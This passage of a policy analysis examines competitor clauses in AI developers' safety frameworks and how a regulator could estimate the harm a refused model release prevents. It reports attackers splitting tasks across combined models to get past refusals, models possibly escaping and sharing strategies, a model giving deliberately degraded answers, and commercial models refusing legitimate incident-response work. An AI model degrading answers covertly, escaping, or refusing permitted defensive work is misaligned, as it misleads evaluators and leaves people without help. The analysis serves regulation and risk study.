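Anthropic's competitor clause began as an emergency exception. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic said that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it adopted a much wider clause, which required only that a rival without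 equivalent safeguards had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, and posed a serious risk to the world. The baseline could therefore include a forecast of a rival's progress. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act.

The clause remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), alongside a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic therefore had an absolute standard, with an exception it could use if a rival was reckless. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, reversed the arrangement. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to achieve whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It aims to follow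 the recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post points out that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had committed to pausing. In one respect, the new policy gives outsiders more information. GovAI notes that Anthropic must now publish a report every three to six months assessing both the overall and the marginal risk of its models.

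OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* sets much tighter conditions than that statement suggests. It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival and to share supporting information, which prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards as the rival's got worse. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent that.

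In May, OpenAI (2026) published a further document to show how its practices fit new laws. In it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI was still using the framework in August, when it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

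In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own safety protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision, which allows it to weaken a model's protection against weight theft if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. This is one of the more convincing uses of a rival as a baseline, at least where the rival's weights are public, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download one about as capable.

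In February 2025 Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model met the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without it. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet that threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other. The same reasoning would excuse both gunmen in Parfit's example, who shoot a person at the same time when either shot alone would have killed him.

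Meta dropped this as its main test in April 2026. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, the usual test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. Both models in the example could now count, and more models may cross a threshold as a result. The old test remains only as one of the ways to reach the critical threshold. Crossing a threshold also no longer rules out going ahead. Meta's instruction for a model above the critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and its instruction for the next level down changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

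The new framework also mixes baselines. Meta includes a catastrophic outcome only if people could not already cause it without general-purpose AI, so the baseline is a world without such AI. But when Meta tests how much a model helps people, the control group may use existing AI models, in which case the experiment measures only what the new model adds to those. A regulator who saw a small effect could not conclude that the model adds little compared with having no AI.

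Microsoft and Amazon both published their frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft considers the help a model gives beyond currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". It is unclear whether Amazon's wording includes rivals' models, and this could decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

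It is unclear whether any developer has used a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce publicly if it did so. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". This is harder to check at Microsoft and Amazon, where comparison with rivals' releases is part of the ordinary assessment. A rival's release could lower their estimate of a model's risk without anyone formally invoking a clause.

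### How small increases add up

A serious weakness of comparing a model with its latest rival is that the baseline moves. Once a regulator approves one applicant's model, that model becomes part of the baseline for the next applicant. Alaga and Chen warn that each new model may then appear safe compared with the last one while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* both compare this to the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

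The arithmetic is the same as for compound interest. Suppose a regulator lets each release exceed the risk of the most dangerous released rival by a fraction *g*, and every developer uses the whole allowance. If the risk starts at *R*, then after *n* releases it is

*R* × (1 + *g*)ⁿ.

With an allowance of 5%, 17 releases multiply the risk by 1.05¹⁷, or about 2.3, which raises the rival's 28 attacks a year to about 64. With an allowance of 10%, they multiply it by about 5, which raises the 28 attacks to about 140. Six developers that each released three models a year would reach 17 releases in less than a year, and each could truthfully say that none of its models had added more than the allowance.

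These numbers are only illustrative, because they assume that each model is as risky as the rule permits and that nothing else changes. In practice, some developers will improve their safeguards, and hospitals will fix some of their software, partly with the help of the same models. But the calculation shows that an allowance that seems trivial for one release can add up to a large one across an industry.

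A rule that permits no increase, such as GAMAB, avoids this in principle, but measurement errors can bring the problem back. Suppose the regulator's tests cannot tell a model that is 5% more dangerous than its rival from one that is equally dangerous. Then a developer can pass with a 5% increase, and so can the next. Random errors do not balance out over time, because the regulator rejects models whose risk it overestimates and approves those whose risk it underestimates. Williams and colleagues consider gradual erosion more likely if companies measure marginal risk inaccurately. They also expect companies to be biased, because competitive pressure gives them a reason to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals'.

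*Marginal risk is BS* objects instead that one developer's part in the risk cannot be very small. The essay counts only three to ten developers at the frontier, so the risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. If all of them together created a 10% chance of catastrophe, an equal share would be between 1% and about 3%, which is still far too high. This is a sound reply to a developer that calls its contribution negligible, but a weaker reply to the competitor claim, because an equal share of the total is not the amount of risk that one refusal would remove. A refusal might remove much less if the other developers took over the missing developer's users.

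### Ways to stop the drift

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve developers' frameworks and warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively over time. A regulator could respond with a fixed baseline, a cap on cumulative risk or an absolute ceiling for each model, though all three have difficulties.

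With a fixed baseline, the regulator compares every model with the same starting point, so the permitted increases cannot compound. If the starting point is 28 attacks and the allowance is 5%, no model may raise the number above 29.4, whether it is the first release or the seventeenth.

But a fixed baseline becomes less useful for deciding whether to refuse a release as conditions change. Suppose a foreign developer has published the weights of a model that lets criminals carry out 60 attacks a year. An applicant whose model allows 30 would still fail the test, even though a refusal might prevent nothing. The baseline also becomes harder to recreate, because a tester who wants to compare a model with the tools of 2021 has to find people willing to work without anything newer. Hospitals' defences change too, so the regulator has to test both the old tools and the new ones against today's hospitals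 instead of copying the figure from 2021.

A cap on cumulative risk lets developers keep comparing their models with the latest rival, while the regulator keeps a running total. Suppose the total starts at 28 attacks, the cap is 40, and each release raises the total by 5%. Seven releases bring it to about 39. The eighth would bring it to about 41, so the regulator refuses it.

This deals with accumulation directly, but it is unfair to the eighth developer, who may have added no more risk than the others. Developers would also have a reason to rush their releases before the allowance ran out. The regulator could reduce both problems by giving each developer a share of the allowance or by prioritizing models with better safeguards. It would still need a reliable estimate of the total risk, which no single developer can provide. Williams and colleagues think that risk is especially likely to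 build up unnoticed where no regulator or other body monitors the total.

An absolute ceiling ignores rivals. The regulator decides how much risk any one model may carry and refuses every model above that level. Anthropic's policy before 2026 was meant to work roughly like this. Under a ceiling, a rival's recklessness cannot weaken the standard. Outsiders can also see if someone weakens it because, as Stelling and colleagues argue, a stated limit on risk provides a reference point.

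Few developers have stated such a limit clearly. All twelve in that review scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If the limit were a number, a regulator would have to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, which is the same problem that makes marginal risk attractive. A ceiling for each model also does not limit the total. If the ceiling is 30 injuries a year and ten chatbots each cause 30 through bad medical advice, all ten comply and 300 people are hurt a year.

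Another reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its own absolute standard was that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. This is a fair criticism of a limit that one company imposes on itself while others ignore it, but a much weaker argument against a limit that a regulator imposes on everyone. It also counts against using the latest rival as the only baseline, because that comparison does not measure the combined risk either.

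A regulator therefore needs at least two figures from each applicant. One should compare the model's risk with that of the models already available, to help estimate what a refusal would prevent. The other should compare it with the risk on a fixed date, the same for every applicant, to show how far the risk has risen. If the first figure is small and the second is large, refusing the newest model will achieve little, because most of the danger comes from models already in use. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A regulator with power over those earlier models could require stronger safeguards on all of them at once, or withdraw the ones that developers can still switch off.

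## Calculating what a refusal would prevent

The harm that a refusal prevents is the total harm if the regulator approves the applicant's model minus the total harm if it refuses. To estimate this, the regulator needs to know how likely the rival is to release its model, when it would do so, and how much harm the two models would do separately and together.

### The formula

Suppose the regulator looks *H* months ahead. The rival releases its model after *T* months with probability *p*, and otherwise does not release it in that period. Three more numbers describe the harm per month:

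- *a* is the harm when only the applicant's model is available;
- *b* is the harm when only the rival's model is available;
- *c* is the harm when both are.

All three leave out harm that would happen with neither model.

If the regulator approves and the rival arrives, the applicant's model is on its own for *T* months and both models are available for the remaining *H* − *T* months. The total harm is *aT* + *c*(*H* − *T*). If the regulator refuses, there is no harm until the rival arrives, and then *b*(*H* − *T*). So the refusal prevents

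*aT* + (*c* − *b*)(*H* − *T*).

If the rival never arrives, approval leads to harm of *aH* and refusal to none, so the refusal prevents *aH*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

harm prevented = *p*[*aT* + (*c* − *b*)(*H* − *T*)] + (1 − *p*)*aH*.

Until the rival releases its model, a refusal prevents all the harm that the applicant's model would do. After that, it prevents only *c* − *b*, the harm that a second model adds to that of the first. The competitor claim is true to the extent that the rival would release its model soon and *c* − *b* is close to zero.

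For the availability claim, the rival is already there, so *T* = 0, *p* = 1 and the refusal prevents (*c* − *b*)*H*. In the earlier hospital example, *b* is 18 attacks a year and *c* is 20, so the formula gives 2, the same result as before.

### Worked cases

In an invented example covering 24 months, a rival has an 80% chance of releasing its model after 6 months. The developer's model and the rival's each lead to one attack a month if only one is available, and the two together lead to 1.2 a month.

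If the regulator approves, there are 6 × 1 + 18 × 1.2 = 27.6 attacks when the rival arrives and 24 when it does not, so the expected number is 0.8 × 27.6 + 0.2 × 24 = 26.88. If the regulator refuses, there are 18 attacks when the rival arrives and none when it does not, so the expected number is 0.8 × 18 = 14.4. The refusal prevents an expected 12.48 attacks, or 46% of the total, even though the rival will probably catch up within six months.

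If the rival is certain to release its model after 6 months, the refusal prevents 9.6 of 27.6 attacks, or 35%. If the rival's model is already on sale, the refusal still prevents 4.8 of 28.8, or 17%, because two models lead to slightly more attacks than one.

The claim nearly succeeds if the rival is certain to arrive after one month and the second model adds nothing (*c* = 1). Approval then leads to 24 attacks and refusal to 23, so refusal prevents 4% of the attacks. An applicant has to establish all of these conditions to get the figure that low.

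The choice of *H* also affects the result. With the original figures, a refusal prevents 63% of the harm over one year and 37% over five, so an applicant will prefer a large *H*. But if the regulator plans to review its refusal after six months, it should set *H* to six months. The rival will not have released its AI by then, so the refusal prevents all 6 attacks.

The formula also assumes that the rival does the same thing whatever the regulator decides. If the regulator may refuse the rival too, *p* is lower after a refusal. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a refusal would leave 10.8 attacks and so prevent 60%.

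### Uncertain dates and different attackers

Forecasts are seldom a single date with a single probability. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) treats when an attacker obtains an adequate substitute as random, with the same chance in every month that the attacker still lacks one. Besides using a rival's release, an attacker might steal a model's weights or train a copy on the answers of a model that its developer hosts. More routes shorten the average wait. If two independent routes would each take two years on average, the faster of the two takes one year on average.

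To use such a forecast, the regulator multiplies *a* by the expected number of months without a substitute, multiplies *c* − *b* by the expected number with one, and adds the results. In the first worked case, these are 9.6 and 14.4 months, which again gives 9.6 + 0.2 × 14.4 = 12.48 attacks. Commey's baseline, chosen for illustration, is an average wait of about 12.6 months. With that baseline, attackers would lack a substitute for about 10.7 of the 24 months, and the refusal would prevent about 13.4 attacks.

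A refusal also affects some attackers more than others. Commey's main point is that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the same capability. A state's hackers may find a substitute within weeks, while an amateur who would have tried a well-known chatbot may never look for one. Suppose each group would carry out half of the 24 attacks. If the professionals get the same help elsewhere after one month and the amateurs never do, a refusal prevents half an attack by professionals and 12 by amateurs, or 52% of the total harm. An applicant who talked only about the professionals would leave out almost all of that reduction.

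### Where the harm figures come from

For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm that each success does, then subtracts the same product for a world without the AI. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a month on hospitals without the applicant's model, and 2% succeed. With the model, they attempt 120, and 2.5% succeed. Successful attacks rise from 2 a month to 3, so *a* = 1.

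Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor, *a*, for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and open weights possibly as more than 1, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. A regulator can use this factor to compare conditions of approval. If access for selected partners caused a tenth as much harm as public access, *a* would be 0.1 during that stage.

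The numbers available for this method are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as their own illustrative estimates. They estimate the world's total losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Errors of that size matter less for the percentage of harm that a refusal prevents, since they may affect the forecasts with and without the refusal equally. They matter a great deal when the regulator compares the harm with the model's value to honest users. An applicant's evidence about its rival is relevant to *b* and *c*, but the forecasts behind *T* and *p* need different evidence.

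### When a refusal does harm

A refusal can make things worse if the applicant's model is safer than the rival's and would draw users away from the rival. Suppose the rival's model is certain to arrive after 6 months. The applicant's model alone does harm of 0.5 a month, the rival's alone does 2, and the two together do 1.5, because some users choose the safer one. Over 24 months, approval leads to total harm of 6 × 0.5 + 18 × 1.5 = 30, and refusal leads to 18 × 2 = 36, so refusal adds 6.

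| Case | *T* | *p* | *a* | *b* | *c* | Harm with approval | Harm with refusal | Prevented by refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival will probably arrive after six months | 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 26.88 | 14.4 | 12.48 (46%) |
| Rival is certain to arrive after six months | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 27.6 | 18 | 9.6 (35%) |
| Rival's model is already available | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 28.8 | 24 | 4.8 (17%) |
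| Rival arrives in a month and the second model adds nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 24 | 23 | 1 (4%) |
| Applicant's safer model draws users from the rival | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 36 | −6 (−20%) |

The last result is sensitive to when the rival arrives and how likely that arrival is. The refusal would reduce harm if the rival took more than 12 months to arrive. It would also reduce harm, on average, if the rival had less than a two-in-three chance of arriving after 6 months.

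The regulator can do better than either decision by refusing now and approving when the rival arrives. Harm is then zero for 6 months and 1.5 a month for the next 18, a total of 27. This works only if users will still switch to the safer model when it arrives late. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, gives some reason to think they might try it. He tracked three releases in early 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers use many companies' models, and found that use of each new model rose quickly and levelled off within weeks.

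But he saw no obvious fall in the use of competing companies' models after any of the three releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users mainly from Anthropic's own previous version, and two Google models seemed to bring in new demand. An applicant that says its safer model will draw away a reckless rival's users should therefore have its own evidence.

How much harm a safer model prevents also depends on who switches to it. People who want medical advice have no reason to prefer the more dangerous chatbot, so a safer one could reduce the number of people who get hurt. But a criminal who wants help with an attack has good reason to stay with the model that provides it, so the safer model could take most of the rival's honest customers without preventing any attacks.

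### Why a second model usually adds harm

The usual competitor claim assumes that *c* equals *b*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also warns that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

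As a fraction, substitution is 1 − (*c* − *b*)/*a*, which is 80% in the first worked case. If the second model adds as much harm as it would have done alone, then *c* = *a* + *b* and substitution is zero. The refusal then prevents *aH*, all the harm from the applicant's model, whether or not the rival releases its own.

For misuse, a rival's model is a full substitute only if attackers know about it, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from having both models. Williams and colleagues worry that an attacker who does not know which model is most dangerous will choose a famous one. If the famous model has strong safeguards, the attacker may fail even though a more helpful model exists. Weakening those safeguards would then add harm that the rival's model was not causing.

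A case from January 2026 suggests how much familiarity and convenience can matter. Websites that make fake nude images of real people already existed when users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts and found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while the other top five websites averaged 79, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). The two counts may not cover the same kinds of image, since Grok's includes ones that were only suggestive, but the gap is so large that many of Grok's users had probably not been using the other sites. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok's output over a few days surpassed other websites' collections of sexualised deepfakes.

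The results of X's tighter safeguards are harder to interpret. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of the images in an early sample from Grok's account on X showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share fell below 10% by mid-January. But Grok's own website and app could still produce far more explicit images, and some users may have moved there, so the drop on X does not measure the harm prevented.

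#### Switching

Ordinary customers do not treat AI models as interchangeable either. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied use through OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. Open-source models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, but their share of the text processed stayed below 30%. Customers evidently cared about something besides price and measured intelligence, such as reliability or how well a model fitted their software.

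Businesses seldom change providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites survey figures showing that 11% of corporate teams had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. It concludes that companies add providers instead of replacing them. Demirer and colleagues found a more mixed pattern, with more firms using several models but most still concentrating their use on one.

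All this evidence concerns legitimate customers. A criminal whose usual model refuses a request has a stronger motive to look elsewhere than a company whose software already runs well. Fradkin's data also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, and come disproportionately from programming and role-playing apps. The market evidence is a good reason not to assume that every attacker would switch to a rival model, but a regulator cannot use it to calculate how many would.

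#### Models used together

Two models used together can also do more harm than the sum of what each does alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested pairs made up of a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that often complies. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that looks harmful, so an attacker can give the first to the capable model and the second to the weaker one.

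In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced working code with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts, while neither exceeded 3% alone. If a developer had already released the weaker model and attackers made the same number of attempts, refusing the stronger one would have prevented about 40 of every 43 successes. This is true even though the stronger model's developer could truthfully say that its model never produced anything malicious and that a less careful rival was already on the market.

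The gain varied widely between pairs. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% of the time with Claude 3 Opus. These models are old, an AI generated the test questions, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The experiment is strong evidence that combining models can matter, but not of how much it matters for current models. An applicant who relies on a rival's model should therefore test it and their own model together as well as separately.

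#### More users and more chances of an accident

If each chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a different set of users, *c* = *a* + *b*. With the other figures from the first worked case, approval leads to 38.4 injuries and refusal to 14.4, so the refusal prevents 24, or 63%. If the two chatbots share some users, the refusal prevents less.

A second, equally risky model nearly doubles the chance of loss of control if the two would escape independently, but raises it less if both would escape only in the same circumstances. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which could more than double the harm.

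### Subtracting the benefits

A refusal also deprives honest users of the model's benefits. The regulator can estimate this loss with the same formula, replacing each month's harm with that month's benefit. Users lose the whole benefit until the rival releases its model, and after that only what the rival's model cannot provide.

Suppose honest users can switch completely to the rival once it arrives. In the first worked case, they then lose an average of 9.6 months of benefit, and the refusal prevents 12.48 attacks. The refusal is worthwhile if a month of the model's benefit is worth less than preventing 1.3 attacks. That comparison requires putting a repaired program, a saved hour of work and an attack on a hospital on the same scale. The formula doesn't provide that scale, and people will disagree about it.

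Commey shows that if attackers find substitutes for a withheld model faster than defenders do, the attackers will have the capability for a period while the defenders lack it. If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, refusing the applicant's model leaves that state's capability unchanged and may deprive the people defending against it of a useful tool. The refusal is then justified only if it prevents enough harm by other attackers, or avoids a large enough risk of permanent damage, to outweigh that loss.

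Safeguards, like refusals, can deny defenders access to AI. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in in July 2026, its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Commey, the commercial models they tried first rejected the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. A regulator that counted the attacks prevented by strict safeguards but ignored cases like this one would overstate their benefit.

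Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control was best in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% when he narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32% when he widened them. Because he chose the ranges himself, these percentages are not probabilities. The ranking depended at least as much on the assumed benefits as on how quickly attackers found substitutes. A regulator that studies the rival closely but guesses at the benefits may therefore misjudge which policy is best.

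### What defenders can do with the time

So far the calculation has included only the harm prevented during a month without the applicant's model. If defenders use that month to repair software, the delay also reduces harm after the rival releases its model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between an AI developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first, deciding how long the defender will have a new model before the attacker gets it. The defender and attacker then race to fix or exploit up to three software flaws over 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from the repair once the defender ships it. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability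 that depends on the player's AI model.

Those probabilities explain the main result. With Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker finds a flaw in a given week with probability 0.31 and builds an attack with probability 0.26, so the two steps take 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks on average. The defender's four steps take about 10 weeks with the same model, so the attacker is usually ready first. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 12 weeks, so a defender with the new model will usually ship a repair before an attacker with the old one is ready, although users still have to install it.

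When both sides of the game shared the same model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as that model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for defenders is 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone gives defenders no head start, because both sides keep the old one. The regulator gets this benefit only if it lets defenders use the model while withholding it from the public.

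Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a similar experience outside the game. With early access to Mythos Preview, it reportedly found and fixed 271 flaws before any public release, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

But the 168 days should not guide a real decision. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated security experts estimate the probabilities from test results and developers' documents. All five ran on the same model, GPT-5.1, and may share its mistakes, so their disagreements probably understate the uncertainty. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates within the range of those disagreements, some head start was still best in 80% to 95% of trials, but the best length was much less stable. With one flaw instead of two, the typical head start for the same pair of models fell to 12 weeks.

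The length of the head start also depends on how much the developer loses from the delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data on that loss, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the best head start was neither zero nor the whole period. They leave competition between developers for future work. Their game assumes that the attacker cannot get an equivalent model from anyone else during the head start, and an applicant making the competitor claim disputes that assumption.

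Commey's model includes that possibility. A head start succeeds if the defenders finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

At Commey's illustrative rates, defenders take about 5 months on average and attackers almost 13. A head start of 168 days then succeeds about 58% of the time. If attackers need only 3 months on average, the chance falls to about 37%. If attackers average 3 months and defenders average two years, even an unlimited head start succeeds only one time in nine. A delay therefore becomes less valuable as a rival approaches, but the regulator can recover some of the value by helping defenders work faster.

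The benefit can be large enough to affect the decision. In the first worked case, a refusal left 14.4 expected attacks, all after the rival arrived. Suppose the regulator lets selected defenders use the applicant's model before then, and their repairs cut those attacks by a fifth, to 11.52. Refusing public access then prevents 57% of the harm instead of 46%. Misuse by the selected defenders, or by someone who gains access through them, would lower that percentage.

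Early access does not guarantee that defenders will make repairs. Commey recommends tying a head start to milestones, such as tested repairs and the number of protected systems, and reviewing the decision if defenders miss them or a new substitute appears.

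## Testing the claim that a rival's model already does the same

A regulator can test the claim that a rival's model already does the same by having both models run side by side. The applicant has to show that the rival's model is equally capable at the harmful task, that its safeguards are no stronger, and that the people the regulator worries about can get it. For the rival's model to fully substitute for the applicant's, those people would also have to switch to it, and no test of the models can show that they would.

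### Equal capability on the harmful task

Two models can be equally good at one hacking task but differ widely at another. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 rated it "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview" in cybersecurity, as CyberScoop reported. Yet Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 could spot the same flaws as Fable 5 in one set of code. Finding a flaw in a short program is much easier than searching a whole operating system for several flaws and combining them into an attack. Before anyone runs a test, the regulator should therefore choose a task that an attacker would need to perform.

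The best evidence comes from independent testers who give both models the same tasks, tools, time and budget. Some tasks should be hard enough that the models sometimes fail, because tasks that every model passes don't separate strong models from weak ones. The tasks should also be new, since published flaws may be in a model's training data. Testers should report every attempt, including failures. A model with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, and after one success its tester can truthfully say that it "can" do the task, even though an attacker would much prefer a model that succeeds every time.

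A government testing body is usually best placed to run such a test, because it can ask both developers for versions of their models without safeguards. An applicant can usually test only the public version of a rival's model.

Developers' own benchmark results are weaker evidence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic reported. Some of these results depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. Simula noted that such practices are common among leading developers, and that Anthropic disclosed more about its comparisons with other models than OpenAI and Google did.

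Results also depend on elicitation, which is the work testers do to draw out a model's abilities, for example by refining their instructions, adding software tools or training the model further. At a product launch, a developer wants its model to look better than the rival's, so it has a reason to put more effort into testing its own. When it makes the availability claim, it wants the two to look equal, so it is tempted to put more effort into testing the rival's. A regulator can compare what the developer tells customers with what it tells officials.

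Tests run on small budgets can also miss differences between models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in an interview that the strength of the Mythos models is searching huge bodies of code for hours (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). He said one security company had spent about a million dollars on such a search. A cheap test on short programs would not measure that ability.

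### Safeguards no stronger than the applicant's

To compare safeguards, testers should send the same harmful requests to both public services through ordinary accounts, then spend equal effort trying to get past any refusals. Outside testers cannot see how well a developer monitors its users. Only the rival knows how many accounts it has closed for misuse and how quickly, and it may have no duty to tell the regulator.

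Open-weight models are simpler to judge. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so the regulator should assume that a determined attacker faces no safeguards. An open-weight rival is therefore the strongest support for an availability claim, provided it is capable enough.

Safeguards can also mislead people measuring capability. Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and it passes many blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A tester who overlooks this may be measuring the wrong model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came second on a set of graduate-level science questions with 93.18%, but fell to 94th place with 55.56% when the evaluators counted refusals as failures. On a test of longer tasks, it passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those where its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The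 two groups of tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap does not show exactly how much the safeguards lowered the pass rate.

A tester can see a refusal but could easily mistake a deliberately poor answer for a lack of skill. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, Fable 5 also gave degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI models. Developers should therefore tell the regulator about every measure that blocks or degrades answers, including those they hide from users, and the regulator should ask the rival to do the same.

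The science score that counts refusals as failures shows what ordinary users get, while the score that leaves refusals out comes closer to showing what an attacker would get after defeating the safeguards. An applicant that quotes the first, lower kind of score for its own model and the second kind for its rival's will make its own model look safer than it is.

Test results also go out of date. A developer can tighten its classifiers overnight, so a two-month-old test may not reflect its current safeguards. The regulator should record the model version and date of each test and repeat it shortly before deciding.

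### Access for the people of concern

The regulator needs to know the rival's stage of release and whether the rival blocks the countries where the likely attackers live. Export law has a procedure for a similar question, known as foreign availability.

Investigators can get the most direct evidence by trying to obtain the rival's model as an attacker would, with an ordinary account and payment method. They can record the identity checks, the price and how soon the service closes an account used for harmful requests. The rival and the companies that host its model can supply records of who has access, though both may have a commercial interest in the result.

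Testers often make the mistake of using special accounts. A security company with approved access may truthfully report that a rival's model writes working attack code, although a criminal with an ordinary account would get a refusal. Publishing the weights does not give everyone equal access either. Stamos told Hendrix that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was too large for ordinary home computers but cheap to run through hosting companies. An attacker who wants to avoid leaving records with a host would still need more powerful computers.

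### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out an attack. In results from May 2026, one model finished 6 of 10 runs on a range and another 3 of 10.

Fisher's exact test measures how likely a gap at least this large would be if the models were equally good. If chance alone had divided the 9 successes in the 20 runs between the two models, one model or the other would have received at least 6 of them about 37% of the time, which gives a *p*-value of 0.37. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when the *p*-value is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant.

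An applicant could not conclude from this test that the models are equivalent. One model finished twice as often as the other, and ten runs each are too few to tell whether it is better or the gap is due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated with Newcombe's method, runs from 12 percentage points in favour of the lower-scoring model to 60 points in favour of the higher-scoring one. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. A tie at 6 out of 10 would still be consistent with a true gap of up to 37 points in either direction.

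A small test is likely to find no significant difference, even if one exists. If the regulator accepted that result as proof of equivalence, applicants would have a reason to run as few tests as possible.

The solution is to change what the applicant has to prove. Before the test, the regulator sets a margin, the largest gap in success rates it will ignore. The applicant must then show that its model's success rate is at most that margin above the rival's. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because it checks that the rival's model is not much worse. A small test now makes the applicant's claim harder to prove, since the uncertainty will be wider than the margin.

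For two models that both truly succeed half the time, the number of runs needed for each is roughly

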